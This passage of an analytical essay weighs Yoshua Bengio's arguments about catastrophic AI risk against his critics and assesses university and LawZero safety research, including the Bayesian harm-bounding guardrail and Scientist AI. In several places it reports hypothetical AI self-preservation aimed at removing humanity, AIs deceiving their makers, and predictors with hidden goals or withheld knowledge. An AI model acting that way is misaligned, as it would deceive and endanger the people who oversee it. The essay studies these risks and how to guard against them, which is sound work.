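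Bengio's July 2024 essay only partly addresses this. He argued that an AI as good as human experts at robotics research would speed up robotics, which would bring the checkpoints closer together. He also said a self-preserving AI would have an incentive to get rid of humanity once it could use robots for physical work, which comes close to accepting the Mila group's condition. But the group's argument assumes an AI that cares about its own survival. In Bengio's simplest scenario, a person tells an AI to kill as many people as possible, and that AI might not care that the power stations will stop afterwards. The checkpoints offer little protection in that case, except where they concern control of weapons.

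Richards and colleagues also compare the case for action to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. They object that an infinite harm would justify action at any probability above zero, which ends reasoned debate. They add that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable.

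Bengio answered that the probability isn't tiny. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and wrote that "probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory". He is right that a 5% chance of a finite loss is an ordinary decision under risk, but his critics don't accept the 5%. In the Munk Debate, LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid strike, which Tegmark estimated at one in 100 million, five million times smaller than the survey's median. Nobody has data that could show which estimate is right, so neither side can refute the other by arguing about Pascal's wager.

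### Present harms

Researchers can think extinction is possible and still object to making it a priority. Richards and colleagues argue that focusing on superintelligence takes attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, because "academics have limited bandwidth" and governments pass only so many laws. They do not want research on existential risk to stop. Two years later, Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, also argued in *What's up with AI* (2025) that the speculative long-term focus "diverts our attention from the very real problems" of today, such as inequality, surveillance and the erosion of trust.

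Kyunghyun Cho of New York University had worked under Bengio and done foundational research on machine translation. In a 2023 VentureBeat interview, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, Cho said that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and found no proposals about AI's current harms or immediate benefits, such as better healthcare.

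Bengio says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it distracts from AI's present harms. In reply he compared AI to climate change, saying that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet in case they distract from child labour, or ignores future sea levels because there are droughts now. He also claimed in 2023 that the alarm was helping, since Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak had begun to speak about regulating AI, and that audits, testing and public oversight would reduce both present and catastrophic harms. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Bengio calls the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

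This is a reasonable answer for politics, because one law can cover several risks and public worry about one of them may help to pass it. But Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing AI models openly could help to prevent a rogue AI while making it harder to break up monopolies or inspect how models work. The answer is weaker for an individual researcher. A professor who spends the next five years on superhuman AI can't spend them on discrimination, even if the two subjects share some methods. Since Bengio was asking for researchers' effort as well as the public's attention, he needed to show that work on superhuman AI was the better use of those years, and the comparison with climate change doesn't show that.

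Cho also objected to the way the media treat "hero scientists". He said that thousands of people had built machine learning over decades, yet the open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He respected both men but thought that their forecasts, like anyone's, were partly subjective. He preferred to show his students his own work, which included designing drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech.

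Bengio has no direct reply to this. He shares Cho's dislike of overconfidence, and in the August 2023 essay he asked people on both sides to admit that they might be wrong. But a year later he argued that "the three most cited experts in the field of AI are now worried", which is the kind of appeal that Cho distrusts. The merit of his longer arguments, though, doesn't depend on who makes them.

### The NeurIPS conference, December 2025

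The dispute about priorities came up again at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, in San Diego. Alex Reisner attended for The Atlantic, and Landymore summarised his article in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. Bengio had said he worried that AIs might deceive their makers and that powerful people might use AI to sway public opinion. He had put the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Reisner complained that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate, or properly addressed chatbots' effects on mental health or the use of artists' work.

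On 2 December the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote to nearly 10,000 people, according to the AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). In her abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argued that optimists and pessimists both wrongly treat superintelligence as the decisive moment. In her view, new technologies upset societies by making difficult things easy. "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" can already produce convincing essays, voices and faces, and so destroys the signs people use to judge effort, honesty and even whether they are dealing with a human. When an audience member objected that such problems were well known, she answered that she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction instead.

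Reisner's complaint may be fair to what Bengio said that week, but it is less fair to his record. The FAQ opens with discrimination and the concentration of power. It also proposes banning the counterfeiting of human identities as strictly as the counterfeiting of money, which is close to what Tufekci was worried about. Her position is closer to Bengio's than her keynote's title suggests. Her group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, accepts in its *Executive Summary* that many of the risks of powerful AI "deserve attention". It is most alarmed that companies will tune chatbots to hold people's attention and then sell the chatbots' persuasive power to the highest bidder or the strongest government. By April 2026 Bengio was telling 80,000 Hours that AI was becoming very good at persuasion and that whoever controlled it could shape public opinion. He and Tufekci still disagree about timing,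 and so about which research should come first.

### Explaining the disagreement

In the August essay, Bengio offered a psychological explanation for the dispute. He wrote that most researchers want to think their work does good and find it painful to suspect that it may be destructive, so they push the thought aside or find a comforting argument. He said he had done this himself and expected that biases still affected his thinking.

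Among Bengio's critics, Cho sees a "savior complex" in people who believe that they alone can see a coming doom and prevent it. Mitchell told Griffiths that AI researchers like to think their work is world-changing, and that a system powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the sociologist Alex Hanna said that researchers such as Bengio and Hinton had "gotten lost in the sauce".

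Either side can also be accused of having a financial interest. Bengio wrote in 2024 that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead, and LeCun and Agüera y Arcas both worked for large AI companies. But Bengio's own nonprofit has raised about $35 million from donors and hopes for hundreds of millions more with government support, which it would be unlikely to get if people thought the danger was imaginary. Bengio has also publicly changed course, which gives him some stake in having been right to do so.

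The psychological account convincingly explains Bengio's own delay, because he had understood Russell's argument and carried on as before. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether a rogue AI could do without human workers. LeCun, Mitchell and the Mila group gave reasons for their views, and their motives don't affect whether those reasons are sound.

### What the field thinks, and who moved

The survey behind the 5% figure was the largest of its kind when Obsolete described it. Half of the researchers gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. The survey later appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites that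 version. Researchers answered the survey about a year after ChatGPT came out, before AI agents were in wide use, so their answers can't be used as a measure of opinion at the end of 2026.

The survey shows that fear of extinction was not confined to a fringe in 2023, but it doesn't show that the fear changed anyone's work. The estimate in Science that 1–3% of AI papers concerned safety comes from roughly the same period, and it suggests that many researchers who saw a real danger kept working on something else. Bengio guessed that about 5% of the field had begun to pay attention to existential risk, but paying attention takes less effort than starting a new research programme.

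Safety had become a normal subject at the big conferences by 2025. On the day of Tufekci's keynote, Shen, Gordon and colleagues taught a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial at NeurIPS, *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), in which Bengio had 20 minutes to talk about his Scientist AI. But we can't tell from a fuller programme how many professors switched to safety, because new doctoral students or company researchers could account for much of the growth.

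The growth in safety work can't be credited to Bengio without evidence about why researchers moved into it. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and Bengio's first essay all came within about seven months, so any of them could explain a rise after mid-2023. Good evidence would be researchers who name him as their reason, or a change among people who heard his appeals that didn't occur among similar people who hadn't. His best-known allies don't provide that evidence, because Russell and Krueger were worried before he was and Hinton had reached his own conclusions. Cho and the three Mila professors, who were among the people best placed to hear him out, publicly disagreed with him.

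## Whether university researchers are well placed to do this work

A professor who accepts Bengio's argument still has to decide whether a university is a good place to act on it. Bengio has given some arguments for doing this work in academia, though never a full case, and colleagues and funders have added others.

### What universities offer

In the June 2026 Bloomberg interview *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents*, Bengio explained why he had put his mission ahead of a company job and added that a professor makes a decent living. Money is a bigger worry for a student with loans than for a famous professor, but his choice reflects the main attraction of a university, which is that nobody there has to ship a product.

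Bengio's account of industry gives a better argument for university researchers being well placed to do this work. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies put all their attention into small changes to their current recipe because they are afraid of falling behind. He said they could afford to try something else but lack the "mental focus". A researcher outside that competition can spend three years on an approach that may fail. Bengio drew no conclusion about universities himself, as he was explaining why companies had not taken up his own method.

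Hugo Larochelle, who now directs Mila, thinks academic researchers still have a significant role in advancing AI, partly through work with fields such as ecology and health care (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*). He has experience in both industry and academia, having previously run Google's AI research lab in Montreal. But his examples concern useful applications more than catastrophic risk.

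University researchers' links with other disciplines could also help with safety, since much of the danger Bengio describes comes from people and institutions. In March 2026, Mila announced a hackathon on the safety of chatbots that young people use for mental health support, a problem that computer scientists can't solve alone.

Universities may also find it easier to win public trust. In his July 2024 essay, Bengio suggested that governments could make AI companies put independent scientists on their boards. He also wanted trustworthy researchers to have controlled access to the companies' code, with technical measures to stop them from taking it. Professors suit both roles better than company employees do, at least if the companies don't fund their labs.

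Universities also train researchers whom other organizations hire. Mila has more than 1,200 researchers and over 140 professors, and many of LawZero's researchers have connections to it.

### What they lack

University researchers most obviously lack computing power. When Canada joined a British programme for alignment research in July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) promised computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", along with grants of up to $1.8 million for researchers in several disciplines. Bengio, who advises the programme, had written a year earlier that the rising cost of the most advanced systems would leave very few organisations able to train them.

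Academics can study models trained by others, but companies keep many of the strongest ones private. In the 2024 essay, Bengio thought that open release might be doing more good than harm, because it made safety research possible in academia and the models were apparently not yet powerful enough to be catastrophic. The second reason is getting weaker. In June 2026 he said that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI can be weaponised, and he expected Chinese models to have similar cyber abilities within 6 to 12 months. If openly released models reach that level, his own reasoning would count against releasing them, and academics would need the controlled access he proposed.

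Degrees are also slow. Mila set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for master's and doctoral applicants for autumn 2027. A doctoral student who starts then and takes four or five years will finish in 2031 or 2032. They would begin their second year in autumn 2028, when METR's trend would reach tasks that take a person a working year. Students do useful work before they graduate, but a thesis about the weaknesses of one generation of models could be out of date long before the defence, while mathematical results stay relevant for longer.

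A new theorem makes a good publication, but months spent cleaning data or keeping a training run going may not. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his project now needs "a lot of engineering", the kind of work that gets a doctoral student the least credit. Slow journals are less of a problem than they used to be, because researchers can post papers online immediately.

Public money can ease some of these shortages. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 and, according to Mila's report on the launch, funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Quebec gave Mila $36 million in February 2026 for AI research and talent in general. These sums can pay for students and moderately sized experiments, but not for training a leading model.

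### What changed at Mila

Bengio gave up two academic leadership posts within a week. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) announced on 25 March that he was stepping back from the top scientific job at the Montreal research consortium. On 28 March he moved from scientific director of Mila to founder and scientific adviser, and Laurent Charlin became interim director. Both institutions said he wanted more time for safety research and international policy. According to Mila, Hugo Larochelle became its permanent scientific director on 2 September.

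Bengio remained a professor at the Université de Montréal and became co-leader of the "AI Safety and Alignment" research group at IVADO. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports his project at Mila on quantitative safety guardrails.

It is harder to tell how far the rest of Mila followed Bengio towards safety research. When the Canadian safety institute launched, Mila counted more than 30 professors and 50 researchers working on "trust, security, and artificial intelligence". That is equal to about a fifth of Mila's current professors but only around 4% of its current researchers. The category is also much broader than Bengio's concerns, and could include people who study privacy or bias and think he exaggerates the danger. A single count also can't show how many of them changed topic after 2023.

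### A result that needed little computing power

Some safety research suits a university well. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to find an upper limit for the probability that an AI's next action will cause harm. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, could then block any action whose limit was too high. All seven authors list a university among their affiliations.

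Nobody knows the true probability of harm. Many theories of how the world works may fit the evidence, and each gives its own estimate. In one analogy, a committee of wise people includes one member who has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member it is. If the committee votes, that member may be outnumbered. It is safer to listen to whichever member with a plausible theory predicts the most harm. Without the plausibility requirement, one absurd theory could block everything.

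To measure plausibility, they use the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability of a theory after seeing the data, and it is proportional to the theory's initial probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data. They prove limits for two situations:

- **Independent data from an unchanging source.** For each theory, multiply its posterior by its estimate of harm, and pick the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's estimate.
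- **Data that depend on earlier events**, such as the AI's own actions. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. Then take the highest estimate of harm among those kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, this estimate is a valid limit at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

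Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable. The result for independent data also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The test of the guardrails used a toy problem called an exploding bandit. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and the average reward of each option depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. The agent wants high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold sets off an explosion and ends the episode. This setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Only 1,024 strings are possible, so an ordinary computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

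Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected actions, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages all the theories' estimates, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

The theory helps explain this. Each string starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At a setting that low, the guardrail would block nearly everything, so in this example an agent with the formal guarantee would hardly be useful.

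A paper that Bengio and colleagues published at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI lists six open problems, with overcaution first. Others are how to estimate posteriors for realistic theories and how to handle errors in the neural network that makes the estimates. Bengio wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that "we need more researchers digging into them". A statistician could work on several of these problems without a data centre. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the paper "a precise, honest first step" and treats its assumptions about the list of theories as the natural place to continue.

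### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio is trying to turn this kind of theory into a working system through LawZero. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* (June 2025) that he founded it "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". He compared the planned system, Scientist AI, to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Companies usually train a language model to predict the next word of human text and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio worries that the prediction also passes on human drives, such as self-preservation. LawZero would keep the neural networks and much of the data but change the format of the data and the training objective. The plan has four steps:

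1. Software labels the data. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as facts.
2. The model learns to assign probabilities to statements. To explain why somebody made a claim, it has to consider whether the claim is true, along with other explanations, such as a mistaken belief.
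3. Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior. Nothing that happens in the world because of the model's answers affects its training score.
4. In use, separate code asks the model how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

The third step is the most important for safety. It gives the model a property Bengio calls consequence invariance, which means that training does not reward the model for the effects of its outputs on the world. For example, a model that learns from a fixed record of past weather gains nothing by causing a storm, whereas a chatbot that learns from users' approval gains by influencing them.

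In April 2026 Bengio promised a theory paper, and LawZero released it on 2 July. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability of a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

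The inequality is useful only if C × R is small, which the authors argue but do not measure. They think R is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way over many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They think C is modest because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

The rarity of dangerous predictors would not be reassuring on its own, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random ones and training still finds them. Comparing predictors with the same score removes part of this worry, since training can't then favour the dangerous ones for their accuracy. But it might still favour them if a network with a hidden goal happened to be easier to reach than an equally accurate network without one, and C could then be very large. The paper's guarantee allows for such an accidental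 advantage only within limits, and experiments are needed to find out whether it stays within them.

The guarantee has other conditions and gaps:

- The authors list requirements for the labelling software but have not supplied a finished algorithm.
- The model can only warn about hazards for which its data contain evidence.
- The proof leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several predictors interacting, and agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor.
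- A network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that a system of this kind might withhold knowledge, though he argued that it would not lie.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". In the Bloomberg interview a month earlier, Bengio had been "very confident" that mathematical guarantees could make AI safe. The paper supports the narrower claim that a predictor trained in this way would be unlikely to develop dangerous goals of its own if the assumptions hold.

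### Money and time

The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero began with US$30 million from donors and later received a grant from the Gates Foundation. By April 2026 it had raised roughly $35 million, far less than the billions it would cost to train a Scientist AI as large as the leading models.

The gap narrowed in September, when Canada and Germany committed money to the project. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that the money would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, but LawZero (2026) described the sum as "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars. At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the full amount would be roughly US$215 million, which is six times what LawZero had raised before but only about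 a tenth of US$2 billion.

The grant also complicates LawZero's claim to independence. According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from "market and government pressures", yet two governments may now provide most of its money. Canada's AI minister welcomed the project as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Bengio wants countries to share the benefits of safe AI, but his funders may not always agree.

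Critics worry most that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of their view. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026. Bengio's own estimated range for the arrival of superhuman AI begins a year after those products are due.

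LawZero's faster option is to retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. This could soon show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees. To keep those guarantees, LawZero must train new models from scratch, starting with small ones that it can compare with ordinary models of the same size.

Even if LawZero's guardrail arrives in time, it will work only if AI companies use it, as BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* pointed out. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours interview doubted that a system that only answers questions could compete with one that acts, and compared an army whose AI advises where to aim with one whose AI does the shooting. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. That would answer the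 objection, but the July proof doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero is still working on them.

Bengio answered the criticism that he may be too late by saying that it would be irrational not to try. This is a better reason for him to continue than for another researcher to join him, since that researcher could work on evaluations or treaty verification instead.

### What his own choice implies

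Bengio's decision to found a nonprofit could discourage the colleagues he urges to act from within universities. He had his own institute, Mila, as well as excellent students and as much prestige as any computer scientist alive, but he still went outside the university to build safe AI. He needed engineers, a lot of computing power and a team that would follow one plan, whereas a university lab consists largely of students who each need a thesis. If Bengio couldn't do this at Mila, a less famous professor is unlikely to manage it elsewhere. On this reading, academics who want to build safe AI should leave their universities, at least temporarily.

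But LawZero also grew out of university work. It started inside Mila, and the Bayesian oracle paper predates it. The 2026 theory paper has 16 authors, of whom ten list LawZero and six list a university, with some overlap. On this reading, professors can work out the theory and train the researchers, and a nonprofit can do the engineering. Bengio's stated reason for founding LawZero fits this reading better, since he complained about industry's lack of attention to safety and not about universities.

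University researchers seem well placed to contribute mathematics, experiments on open models and policy research, where a good idea or an independent voice can matter more than a large budget. They are probably not well placed to train a new kind of model at full scale, but a professor can sometimes join an organisation working on this without leaving the university. Adam Oberman, who co-wrote the theory paper, lists affiliations with both LawZero and McGill University.
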